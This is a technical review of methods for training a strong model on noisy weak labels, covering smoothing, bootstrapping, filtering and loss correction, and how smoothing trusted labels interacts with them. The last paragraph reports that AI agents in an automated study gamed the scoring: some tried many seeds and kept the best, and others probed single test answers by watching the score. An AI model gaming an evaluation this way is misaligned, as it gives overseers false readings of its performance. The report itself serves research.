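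Even the label noise in this test is probably milder than that from a weak labeller with a systematic bias. The images' error probabilities are centred on 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so only about 16% of images are more likely to get a wrong label than the right one. For the rest, the true class is still the most likely label. This isn't true of the pairs that the labeller with a preference for longer answers gets wrong.

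Adaptive smoothing could do particular harm to trusted labels when the student has learned a mistake. Suppose the student has learned to prefer longer answers and gives a trusted label for a shorter answer a probability of only 10%. The adaptive rule would treat this label as a likely error and set its smoothing rate to 0.9, which under the usual formula cuts its target from 1 to 0.55. This would weaken the labels that could correct the student's mistake, so a developer who uses adaptive smoothing should apply it only to the weak labels.

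## How are weak labels weighted and blended by confidence?

A wrong weak label does less harm if the student trains on it less, or trains partly towards another answer. Many methods do this with a blended target:

(1 − w)·label + w·second source

The blended target gives weight 1 − w to the given label and w to a second source, where w is between 0 and 1. Several papers report 1 − w instead of w. The second source is often the student's own prediction, but it can be another model's. Label smoothing has the same form, with the uniform distribution as the second source and w = α. The methods below differ mainly in how they set w. Some use a constant or a schedule, and others vary w between examples according to the teacher's confidence, the student's confidence or a learned score.

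### What blending does to the gradient

The gradient on the logits is still the prediction minus the target. If the second source is the student's current prediction p, and training treats it as a constant, the gradient is

p − (1 − w)·y − w·p = (1 − w)·(p − y)

Blending in the student's own probabilities with weight w multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1 − w. This only gives the example less weight and doesn't push the student towards its own answer.

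Blending a weak label with the student's hardened prediction, which puts all the probability on the student's top answer, can let the student keep an answer that differs from the label. Suppose there are two classes and the student's top answer differs from a hard weak label. The blended target gives probability w to the student's answer and 1 − w to the label's. Training on this example pushes the student to switch answers if w is below 0.5, but lets it keep its own if w is above 0.5.

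### Bootstrapping with a constant weight

In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) blended the labels in each batch with the network's current predictions, using the same weight w for every example. They hoped that better predictions would give better targets, which would improve the predictions further. They also warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

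They tested a hard version, which uses the model's top answer, and a soft version, which uses its predicted probabilities. The soft loss equals (1 − w) times the cross-entropy plus w times the entropy of the prediction. Training doesn't hold the prediction in the target constant, so minimising this loss also rewards confident predictions, whereas the confidence penalty that Pereyra and colleagues used discourages them.

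The hard version worked better. On MNIST digits whose wrong labels followed a fixed pattern, the best w was 0.2 for the hard version and 0.05 for the soft one. The hard version clearly beat ordinary training and nearly matched a network that learned the pattern of errors explicitly, while the soft version helped only slightly. Accuracy at recognising emotions from faces was 85.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with the soft version and 86.8% with the hard one. The largest gain came when labels were missing rather than wrong. In photographs where annotators hadn't marked every person, the hard version raised average precision at detecting people from 30.9% to 44.6%.

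Later results with a constant weight are less encouraging. Zhou, Li and colleagues (*Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise*, 2022) tried w = 0.2 with symmetric noise from 20% to 50%. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary training at every noise level on CIFAR-10, and only one or two points higher on CIFAR-100. The best constant also changed with the noise level, which a developer may not know.

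### The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues is a form of hard bootstrapping in which w follows a schedule. For a two-class task, each training step works like this:

1. The student gives each example in the batch a probability of belonging to the first class.
2. The method picks a threshold that exactly half of these probabilities exceed. It hardens those to 1 and the rest to 0.
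3. The student trains on a blend of the teacher's probability, with weight 1 − w, and the hardened prediction, with weight w.

The weight rises steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold uses the fact that both classes are equally common, which stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example. The threshold made a significant difference in only a few settings, and it is practical only when there are few classes.

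Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 80%, but the student's hardened prediction is B. The target gives B a probability of 0.6 at w = 0.5 and 0.8 at w = 0.75. Once w reaches 0.5, the target gives the student's answer the higher probability in every disagreement unless the teacher is completely certain. The student therefore learns most from the weak labels early in training. After that, a label that contradicts the student mostly limits how confident the student becomes.

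The confidence loss raised the median PGR on 22 language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest teacher was paired with the largest student. The student agreed with its teacher less often, mainly because it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it lowered accuracy on some tasks. A different method did best on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task most like choosing the better of two answers. That method first trained the model on the text of the comparisons without the preference labels.

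### A separate weight for each example

A constant or scheduled w treats plausible and implausible labels alike. In 2020, Yang, Feng and colleagues, in *Webly Supervised Image Classification with Self-Contained Confidence*, set the weight from the model's own confidence in each label. Their images came from web searches, with the search query as the label. The method has two stages:

1. Train a model on all the web labels. For each image, record its probabilities for every class, including its probability c for the web label.
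2. Train the model further on a blend of the web label, with weight c, and the recorded probabilities, with weight 1 − c. Here w = 1 − c.

The recorded probability for the web label is c, so the blended target for that class is c + (1 − c)·c. This is 0.99 when c is 0.9, 0.75 when c is 0.5, and 0.19 when c is 0.1, so a plausible label stays almost hard and an implausible one has little effect.

Yang and colleagues reached 77.17% accuracy on half the classes of the WebVision dataset by using these weights and averaging the predictions over similar images. No constant weight did better. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with about 20% wrong labels, the second stage raised accuracy from 84.1% to 84.9%. The method needs a separate first stage because, when the team tried to learn the confidences and train on them at the same time, poor early predictions distorted the training. By the time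 the confidences were reliable, the learning rate was too low to correct the errors.

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, found a way to learn the weights during training. Each example has a trust value, equal to 1 − w, which starts at 1. The second source is the model's current probabilities, held constant, so a low trust value simply gives the example less weight. Gradient descent also adjusts the trust value itself, using the slope of the loss with respect to it:

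−ln p_label − H(p)

The first term is the surprisal of the given label, which is higher when the model assigns that label a lower probability. The entropy H(p) is the average surprisal we would see if the model's probabilities were correct. Trust rises when the label's surprisal is below H(p) and falls when it is above. With two classes, the dividing line is a probability of 50%. If the model gives the label 90%, the slope is −0.22 and trust rises slowly. At 10%, the slope is 1.98, so trust falls nine times as fast.

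After five epochs, LiNC fits three overlapping bell curves to the examples' trust values and uses them to sort the examples into noisy, ambiguous and clean groups. For the noisy group only, it trains on the model's probabilities for five more epochs and then replaces the labels with the model's top answers.

Moturu and colleagues tested LiNC on ten medical image datasets with symmetric noise. At 50% noise, LiNC averaged 80.2% accuracy at the end of training, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. But across all noise levels, it raised the best accuracy reached during training by an average of only 1.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing late memorisation, and a developer with some trusted labels could probably get much of it by using them to decide when to stop training. LiNC can also lower accuracy when few labels are wrong, because it always searches for a noisy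 group. On one dataset with 10% noise, final accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.5%.

The trust values may be useful even without the relabelling. On one dataset with 20% noise, a randomly chosen wrong label had a lower trust value than a randomly chosen right one 98% of the time. Someone checking labels by hand could start with those that have the lowest values.

### Keeping or dropping examples

Filtering keeps or drops each example instead of giving it a gradual weight. The simplest filter keeps the labels the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues tried training on only the top 5% to 20% of each class. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were, even though the teacher's confidence was usually well calibrated. A stricter filter leaves fewer wrong labels but also fewer examples, and there is less to gain from filtering when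 more of the labels are already right.

*Trust Functions* (2026) replaces the teacher's stated confidence with a learned score. A small network takes the teacher's internal activations at the last token of its answer as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. The network learns this from a source dataset with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores. For multiple-choice questions and mathematics, the source was a different benchmark of the same type. For chess, it was a separate set of puzzles from the same collection.

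The table shows accuracy for some of the largest students. All the trained students in a row used the same number of examples:

| Task, teacher and student | Random weak labels | Teacher's most confident | Learned filter | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Multiple choice, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
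| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Across all the student sizes tested, the filter statistically matched or beat correct labels in six of eight multiple-choice comparisons and five of eight in chess. The OLMo2 chess result is an exception. In the Qwen3 chess result, the two students trained on different puzzles, and the choice of puzzles explains most of the filter's advantage over correct labels. When the researchers kept the filter's puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, accuracy was 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. The filter favours easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the advantage, since a random selection of equal difficulty gave only 35.9%.

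The filter works less well when the type of task changes, for example from multiple choice to chess. A developer with 1,000 trusted pairs of answers could avoid this problem by using them as the source dataset. The weak labeller would label the same pairs and get about 200 wrong, which would give the filter examples of both correct and incorrect labels. If the labeller is a model, it must not have trained on those pairs, or its labels on them would be unusually accurate.

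Some of the trusted pairs could also help to choose the cut-off score. If n held-out pairs pass a cut-off fixed in advance, and a share r of their weak labels is wrong, the true error rate above the cut-off is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 300 pairs with 2% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 9.1%. Trying many cut-offs and choosing the best weakens this guarantee.

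*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) keeps every example but replaces some weak labels with the student's own answers. The method trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using science questions with correct answers from the ARC benchmark. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer (w = 1). Otherwise it trains on the weak label, with 10% of the average label of similar questions mixed in.

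They compared this with ordinary training and the confidence loss, using a student with 14 billion parameters:

| Teacher and task | Teacher's accuracy | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
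| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method did best every time, but it also had correct ARC answers that the other methods lacked. To check how much these contributed, Lang and colleagues trained a student on the ARC answers and all the weak labels together. With the Qwen-1.8B teacher, this gave about three quarters of the selective method's improvement over ordinary training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. So trusted labels from a related task can help considerably even when they aren't used to select weak labels.

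The student's estimates of which questions it can answer also transfer unevenly. After training on ARC, the student ranked questions it could answer above those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and 0.79 on BoolQ, but 0.48 on grade-school mathematics, slightly worse than chance.

### Letting trusted labels set the correction

Gold Loss Correction, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, uses trusted labels to estimate the table of labelling errors:

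1. Train a model to predict the weak labels.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each true class and average its predicted probabilities. Each average becomes one row of the table.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with forward correction from this table for the weak labels and the ordinary loss for the trusted ones.

They tested the correction on film reviews with two classes, using about 390 trusted reviews, 5% of the data, and averaged test error over corruption strengths from 0 to 100%. When corruption replaced labels with random ones, the error was 24.2% with correction, 27.5% for training on everything without correction, and 45.4% for training only on the trusted reviews. When corruption always flipped labels to the other class, the gap was much larger, with an error of 24.9% with correction and 50.2% without. Correction helps more here because labels that are nearly always wrong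 are as informative as labels that are nearly always right, as long as the table shows which they are.

Trusted labels can instead be used to train a model whose predictions are blended with the weak labels. On the same reviews, this gave error rates of 43.4% and 48.8%, because a model trained on so few examples predicts poorly.

The error table can't show which examples the labeller gets wrong. A labeller that always prefers the longer answer has the same 80% and 20% entries as one that makes random errors, so the student can learn about the affected pairs only from the trusted examples in the third step.

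In their 2022 study, Zhou and colleagues used trusted labels to set the weights directly. At each step, their method compares the gradient from a batch of trusted examples with the gradients from each weak label and from the model's own top answer. A weak label gets weight only if a step towards it would also reduce the loss on the trusted batch, and the same rule applies to the model's answer. They compared several methods on images with symmetric noise, with 1,000 correctly labelled images available to the last three:

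| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.9% | 81.3% | 59.6% | 44.4% |
| Bootstrapping, w = 0.2 | 85.2% | 79.2% | 61.8% | 45.8% |
| Distillation from the trusted set | 88.0% | 80.0% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
| Gold Loss Correction | 91.4% | 86.4% | 68.8% | 57.9% |
| Learned weights | 92.2% | 88.5% | 71.8% | 64.5% |

The learned weights on the label and the model's prediction don't have to add up to 1, so the method can reduce the influence of an entire example when neither is reliable. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, forcing the weights to add up to 1 lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 64.8%. Learned weights also did well on real labeling errors. On Clothing1M, with about 14,000 checked labels, they reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for Gold Loss Correction.

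### When a model confirms its own mistakes

The main risk of using a student's predictions as targets is reinforcing its mistakes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias. They gave a network correct labels for part of CIFAR-10 and used its own predictions as targets for the rest. With 4,000 correct labels, the error rate was 11.4%, and it fell to 7.2% when they blended pairs of images and their labels for training. With only 500 correct labels, it was 32.1% even with blending. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also finds that the bias is worse when correct labels are scarce, and suggests that much of it arises early in training.

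With 500 correct labels, a batch of 100 images contained only about one correctly labelled image. Arazo and colleagues reduced the bias by setting a minimum number of these images per batch. In the worked case, a batch of 100 pairs would contain about ten trusted ones, and a developer could raise that number by also setting a minimum.

The 2022 study of learned weights tests this more directly, with a version that ignored the given labels and trained only on the network's own answers. On CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise, this version reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for ordinary training. With 40% noise it reached 47.1%, compared with 49.2%, so using the given labels was better than ignoring them even when 40% were wrong.

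The confidence loss can fail in the same way. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher, it left the student at 62.2% accuracy, below both ordinary training (65.9%) and the teacher (64.9%). With the better teacher, it raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%. One explanation is that the student's own answers must be mostly right by the time w becomes large, but Lang and colleagues didn't test this.

Systematic errors are harder to catch, as with online and adaptive smoothing, because a student that has learned to prefer longer answers predicts the same labels as the labeller. Its hardened prediction matches all 9,000 weak labels, so blending leaves those targets unchanged, and LiNC would keep trust high for the 1,800 wrong ones. If LiNC also covered the trusted pairs, it would weaken the roughly 200 that contradict the student's predictions, as adaptive smoothing would. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge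 that repeated systematic errors can cause this problem in their method.

Fixing w at 0 for the trusted pairs protects those 200 labels but doesn't remove the 1,800 wrong weak labels. Removing them requires a rule that compares weak labels with trusted ones rather than with the student's predictions. A filter trained on the trusted pairs could do this if the affected pairs share a recognisable feature. Weights based on trusted gradients would also respond to the conflict. If the student gives the longer answer 95% every time, the 200 contradicting pairs contribute a total gradient of 190 against this preference, while the other 800 contribute only 40 in favour. Weak labels that favour longer answers would then tend to get no weight. But the two gradients cancel once the student's confidence falls to 80%, so unless the student can distinguish the two kinds of pair, it would become less certain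 without choosing the shorter answer any more often.

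## What happens when the trusted targets in a blend are smoothed?

No published experiment seems to have smoothed only the trusted labels in a mix of trusted and weak ones while changing nothing else. A few studies come close, but most of what follows is derivation and assumes two classes unless stated otherwise. The derivation suggests that smoothing a small trusted set at the usual rate changes the average target very little. The greater risk is in methods that use a target's probability to judge whether a label is reliable.

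### The closest experiments

Several methods for noisy labels smooth only the labels that look clean. *Jo-SRC* (2021) counts a label as clean if it is close enough to the network's prediction. The target for a clean label puts 0.4 of the probability on the labelled class and spreads the other 0.6 over the remaining classes. The other images get new targets from a running average of the network.

One test used photographs in 80 classes, with 20% symmetric noise and some images that belonged to none of the classes. Ordinary training reached 29.4% accuracy, training on only the clean group with smoothed labels reached 57.1%, and the full method reached 65.8%. The gain from 29.4% to 57.1% reflects both discarding doubtful images and smoothing the labels of the rest. No version used hard labels for the clean group, so the test doesn't show how much of that gain came from smoothing.

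*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) extends this method with a check on each image's nearest neighbours. It smooths clean labels at settings from 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the dataset. Its sensitivity tests vary eight other settings but not the amount of smoothing. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) also smooths only apparently clean labels. Its ablations remove the selection steps but not the smoothing.

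Apparently clean labels differ from trusted ones because the network selects those that match its own predictions, so a systematic error it has already learned would pass as clean. The high smoothing settings depend on having many classes. With two classes, a setting of 0.6 would reverse the label, leaving 0.4 on the labelled answer and giving 0.6 to the other.

*Better (pseudo-)labels for semi-supervised instance segmentation* (2024) smoothed only human-labelled data when training a teacher to outline objects in photographs. Uniform smoothing didn't improve the teacher, but giving more of the softened probability to similar classes raised its average precision by up to 10 points with 1% of the annotations. However, this teacher trained without any weak labels, and a task with only two possible answers has no similar classes to favour.

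*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested the reverse in image classifiers trained on pictures altered to mislead them. The study kept hard targets for CIFAR-10's own labels and smoothed only the labels that another classifier had given to extra images. Accuracy on altered pictures fell, with no clear relation to the smoothing rate. Smoothing only the weak labels therefore doesn't reliably help either, at least in this unusual kind of training.

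*Meta-Learning Guided Label Noise Distillation for Robust Signal Modulation Classification* (2024), which deals with radio signals, keeps trusted labels hard, smooths the untrusted labels that look right, and applies loss correction to the rest. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) argues that soft labels make a model fit wrong labels less closely but also hinder learning from clean ones, which is an argument for treating labels this way.

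### Separate rates for trusted and weak labels

The best theoretical case for smoothing trusted labels comes from the formula for the best rate under symmetric noise, (α* − 2e)/(1 − 2e). Wei and colleagues derived it for a whole dataset, but a developer who knows which labels are trusted can apply it to each group separately. If the best rate for correct labels, α*, is 0.1, the worked case gives:

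| | Noise rate | Best rate | Target for the labelled answer | Average target for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 2% | +0.06 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Weak | 20% | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.95 |

Both groups now have the same average target, which no single smoothing rate can achieve. The noise rate over all 10,000 pairs is 18.2%, for which the formula gives a smoothing rate of −0.42. With that smoothing rate, the trusted labels would average 1.18, above the maximum probability of 1, and the weak labels would average 0.92.

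However, under the formula, the weak labels need a much larger change than the trusted ones. A developer who smooths only the trusted labels leaves the averages at about 0.95 and 0.80. The positive rate for trusted labels also depends on α*, which nobody has measured for this kind of data. If α* is 0.04, the 2% of errors already soften the labels enough, and the best smoothing rate is zero.

Separate rates don't help if the weak errors are systematic. For the labeller that always prefers the longer answer, separate rates would lower the average target for the better answer in the affected pairs from about 0.10 to −0.13.

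One experiment did measure separate rates, and its result points the other way. Fonseca, Font and Serra (2019), in *Model-agnostic Approaches to Handling Noisy Labels When Training Sound Event Classifiers*, trained a network on sound clips in 20 classes. They used estimates of label noise to divide the classes into a cleaner and a noisier group, then smoothed the noisier group more. The accuracies below are averages over seven runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

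| Smoothing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% ± 0.6 |
| 0.10 for every class | 66.8% ± 1.0 |
| 0.15 for every class | 67.1% ± 1.1 |
| 0.10 for cleaner classes, 0.20 for noisier ones | 68.1% ± 0.8 |

The intervals for the last two rows overlap, and the last row is the better of two spacings tried, so this is weak evidence. Splitting the classes into three groups gave no further gain.

More smoothing may have suited the noisier classes because most of the wrongly labelled clips contained sounds that belonged to none of the 20 classes. The formula assumes that every example has a correct class, but these clips have none, so a softer target makes sense. That reason doesn't apply when one of two answers is always better. The dataset also contains a small set of manually checked clips, but Fonseca and colleagues trained only on the noisy part, so they didn't test trusted labels.

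Researchers also disagree about which examples need more smoothing. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes one rule that smooths most when the model is confident, and another that implies more smoothing near the boundary between classes. An easy trusted pair would get a lot of smoothing under the first rule and little under the second.

### How much a small trusted set can change

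Suppose the trusted labels are all correct, the weak errors are random, and the student can't tell the two groups apart. Smoothing the trusted tenth at α = 0.1 then lowers the average target for the better answer from 0.82 to 0.815 (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8). The logit gap that best fits this average falls from 1.52 to 1.48, so the student's confidence should hardly change.

The effect grows if the developer gives trusted labels more weight, or repeats them:

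| Trusted share of the loss | Average target, hard | Average target, smoothed | Best logit gap, hard | Best logit gap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.815 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.875 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.935 | 3.89 | 2.67 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.95 | no limit | 2.94 |

In the worked case, showing each trusted pair nine times per epoch brings the trusted share to 50%. The last row describes a student that trains first on weak labels and then only on trusted ones, as in Mallen and Belrose's experiments. Smoothing has its largest effect there, because no weak labels remain to soften the average.

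Repetition also makes memorisation more likely. At nine showings per epoch, the student sees each trusted pair 90 times in ten epochs. Once it can recognise individual pairs, the average over the whole dataset no longer limits its confidence on them. Hard targets then keep widening the logit gap on each trusted pair, while smoothed targets stop it at 2.94. Smoothing therefore also limits the student's confidence in the 20 trusted labels that are wrong. It may make the student less overconfident on new pairs too, but this is conjecture.

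Smoothing makes it harder for trusted labels to outweigh weak labels that disagree with them. If the weak labeller always picks the longer answer, about 200 trusted labels conflict with 1,800 hard weak labels in the affected fifth. A student that can recognise this group but not the individual pairs will learn whichever answer has the higher average target. If the trusted labels are all correct, hard trusted labels balance the weak labels when repeated nine times. Smoothed trusted labels need ten repetitions, because each target is only 0.45 above one half instead of 0.5. In general, smoothing multiplies the number of repetitions needed by 1/(1 − α).

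### Ranking labels by confidence

Many methods for filtering or weighting labels use a label's probability as a measure of its reliability. These methods rank a trusted label smoothed to 0.95 below a weak label to which the teacher gives 0.99. A filter that keeps only the most confident labels could therefore discard trusted labels and keep weak ones, even if the trusted labels are right 98% of the time and the weak ones 80%.

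The same problem arises when a method combines two labels for one pair. Suppose the trusted label gives answer A a probability of 0.95 and the weak label gives answer B a probability of 0.99. Averaging them gives A a probability of 0.48. Treating them as independent evidence and adding their log-odds gives A 0.16. With a hard trusted label, A would win under either rule.

Most of this error comes from the teacher's overconfidence. If the weak label had a confidence of 80%, matching its true reliability, and the trusted label had 98%, adding the log-odds would give A a probability of 92%. The developer can use held-out trusted pairs to calibrate the teacher before combining the labels. It is also safer to record separately which labels are trusted, and to smooth them only after any filtering or weighting.

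### Blending with the student's prediction

A developer might also blend smoothed trusted targets with the student's own predictions, giving the predictions weight w. If the method uses the student's probabilities and holds them constant, blending only multiplies the gradient by 1 − w. For any w below 1, the gradient still reaches zero at 0.95, which depends only on the smoothing rate.

If the student's hardened prediction agrees with the trusted label, blending raises the target from 0.95 to 0.95(1 − w) + w, which is 0.975 at w = 0.5 and about 0.99 at w = 0.75. The effective smoothing rate is α(1 − w), so most of the smoothing disappears at high w.

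When the student disagrees with the trusted label, smoothing makes it easier for the student's mistake to persist, because the blended target starts to favour the student's answer at w = 0.47 instead of 0.5.

Smoothing the finished blend instead of the trusted label avoids the first problem but can create another. The table shows where the student's confidence stops rising when it agrees with the label:

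| What the student adds to the blend | What the developer smooths | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its probabilities | The trusted label | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Its probabilities | The finished blend | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Its hardened answer | The trusted label | 0.975 | 0.99 |
| Its hardened answer | The finished blend | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the second row, each step softens a prediction that earlier steps have already softened, so the student ends up less confident than you would expect from either the label or α.

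The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues uses hardened answers. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes the self-training term as a way to increase the strong model's confidence in itself, whereas smoothing lowers confidence. The student has no trusted labels in the standard weak-to-strong design, so the self-training term and smoothing conflict only if a developer adds some to the blend.

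Evidence from semi-supervised learning, where a model labels some of its own training data, supports the concern about hardened answers. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) explains that training on the model's own hard labels is closely related to minimising the entropy of its predictions. It found that such methods improved accuracy over a model trained only on the few labelled examples, but worsened calibration.

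*Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) compared hard and soft targets on a version of CIFAR-10 that represents images as graphs. Individual models reached 56.2% accuracy with hard targets and 56.0% with soft ones, a difference well within the variation between runs, but their calibration was worse with hard targets.

### Learned trust values

The rule that Moturu and colleagues derived for updating LiNC's trust in each label assumes that the label is one-hot. For a two-class target t, the slope of the loss with respect to the trust value becomes

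(p − t)·ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the student's probability for the labelled answer. Trust falls when the slope is positive. With t = 1, this happens only when p is below 0.5, so the student has to disagree with the label. With t = 0.95, it also happens when p is above 0.95, even if the label is right:

| Student's probability for the label | Slope, hard label | Slope, label smoothed to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
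| 10% | 1.98 | 1.87 |
| 90% | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| 95% | −0.15 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.05 | 0.18 |

The effect could be large at the settings Moturu and colleagues used. They update the trust values with a learning rate of 1 and shrink each value by a tenth at every update. If the student assigns 99% probability to a correct trusted label throughout the five-epoch warm-up, with one update per epoch, trust falls from 1 to about 0.78 for a hard label but to 0 for a smoothed one. The method would probably sort the smoothed label into the noisy group. In practice, the student would usually start by assigning the correct label a lower probability, so trust would begin to fall later.

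Lower trust also weakens the smoothing, because the pull back towards 0.95 is proportional to the trust value. The pull disappears for the examples on which the student is most overconfident. After the warm-up, LiNC replaces the labels in the noisy group with the student's top answers. Here the top answer is correct, so the replacement keeps the correct class but turns the smoothed target into a hard one. A developer who ranked examples from lowest to highest trust to find labelling errors would also find correct trusted labels near the top of the list.

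Fixing the trust value at 1 for trusted examples prevents all of this. If a developer still wants to learn those values, the slope should use the original hard label, and only the loss that trains the student should use the smoothed label.

### Estimated error tables

Gold Loss Correction uses the trusted examples of each class to estimate its table of labelling errors. Smoothing changes this table only if the smoothed probabilities are used as weights, so that each trusted example counts 95% towards its labelled class and 5% towards the other, instead of entirely towards one class.

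With two equally common classes and a true noise rate of 20%, the estimated rate becomes

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23

Errors in the trusted labels have a similar effect. In the worked case, their 2% error rate raises the estimate to 21.2% without smoothing and 24.1% with it.

Overestimating the noise rate makes loss correction too strong. If the true rate is 20% but the estimate is 23%, backward correction gives targets of about 1.43 and −0.43 instead of 1.33 and −0.33, and the average target for the correct answer is 1.06 instead of 1. Smoothing the trusted labels would therefore make the student more confident on the weak ones, although smoothing is meant to reduce confidence. The 2024 method for radio signals avoids this because it estimates the table with Gold Loss Correction and trains on the trusted labels without smoothing.

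### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an automated study that produced a large collection of recipes for handling weak labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open-weight models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The training pairs came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, and the test pairs came from those and two other benchmarks.

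The hand-tuned PGR of 0.23 took two researchers seven days, and the agents' 0.97 took nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 five days and about $18,000. The post describes five of the agents' recipes:

| Recipe | Treatment of doubtful labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Epiplexity | Smooths the least learnable 40% | 0.62 |
| MDL Curriculum | Leaves the less confident half for a second phase of training | 0.68 |
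| Overlap Density | Drops the lower-scoring half | 0.75 |
| EM Posterior | Combines them with the strong model's own judgement | 0.78 |
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Samples them less often | 0.93 |

Epiplexity is the only one that uses label smoothing as such. It has four steps:

1. Split the data in two, train the strong model on the weak labels of each half, and use it to relabel the other half.
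2. Train on the new labels and record how far the loss on each example falls between its first and last appearance.
3. Leave the 60% of labels with the largest falls unsmoothed. Pull the rest towards 0.5, most strongly for those with the smallest falls.
4. Train the final student on all the examples.

The pseudocode suggests that the smoothing rate grows with the square of an example's distance below the 40% cut-off. If so, a label halfway down that group gets a rate of 0.25, which turns a target of 0.9 into 0.8, and the last label becomes 0.5.

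This recipe could smooth correct trusted labels along with the wrong ones. The loss may fall very little on a random error, but also on an easy pair that the student got right from the start. If the student initially gives a trusted label a probability of 95%, the loss starts at about 0.05 and can fall by at most that much, so the label could land in the bottom 40% along with the noise. A trusted label that corrects a mistake starts with a high loss, so it stays sharp if the student learns it.

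EM Posterior softens labels by calculation instead of by rank. It has the strong model compare the two answers in both orders with several prompts, and uses the results as a prior. It then estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the two with Bayes' rule. If the prior gives answer A 60% and a labeller that is right 80% of the time chooses B, the new target gives A 27%. If the labeller is right only half the time, the target stays at 60%. Tempering then keeps confident targets sharp and softens uncertain ones. The student trains on these targets, and the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate everything twice.

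A trusted label would fit into the same calculation without a separate smoothing rate. With the same prior, if trusted labels are right 98% of the time, one for B gives B a target of 97%. But the result depends heavily on the prior. If the strong model assigns the longer answer a 95% probability and the trusted label is for the shorter one, the shorter answer's target is only 72%. As under adaptive smoothing, the trusted labels that contradict a learned mistake would get the most softening.

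The recipe with a PGR of 0.93 changes how often the student trains on each example. It finds a direction inside the strong model that separates better answers from worse ones, whichever order they appear in. An example's sampling weight is the higher of the direction's confidence and the weak label's confidence if the two agree, and a small fraction of the lower one if they disagree. A trusted label smoothed to 0.95 could therefore get less weight than a weak label at 0.99.

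A later stage of the same recipe adjusts the student toward consistent, confident predictions, which would tend to undo any smoothing of the targets.

Overlap Density shows that smoothing can also raise a label's rank. Part of its score peaks at moderate uncertainty, at a probability of about 0.89, so smoothing a trusted label from 1 to 0.95 would bring it closer to that peak.

None of these recipes used trusted labels in the student's training data, and the post gives no separate result for smoothing. The recipes also differ in many ways at once, so their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

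The scores are also probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so the test set worked as a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best one. Others recovered individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries. But choosing the version with the best score also inflates scores. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 equally good versions would score about 0.13 too high on average.

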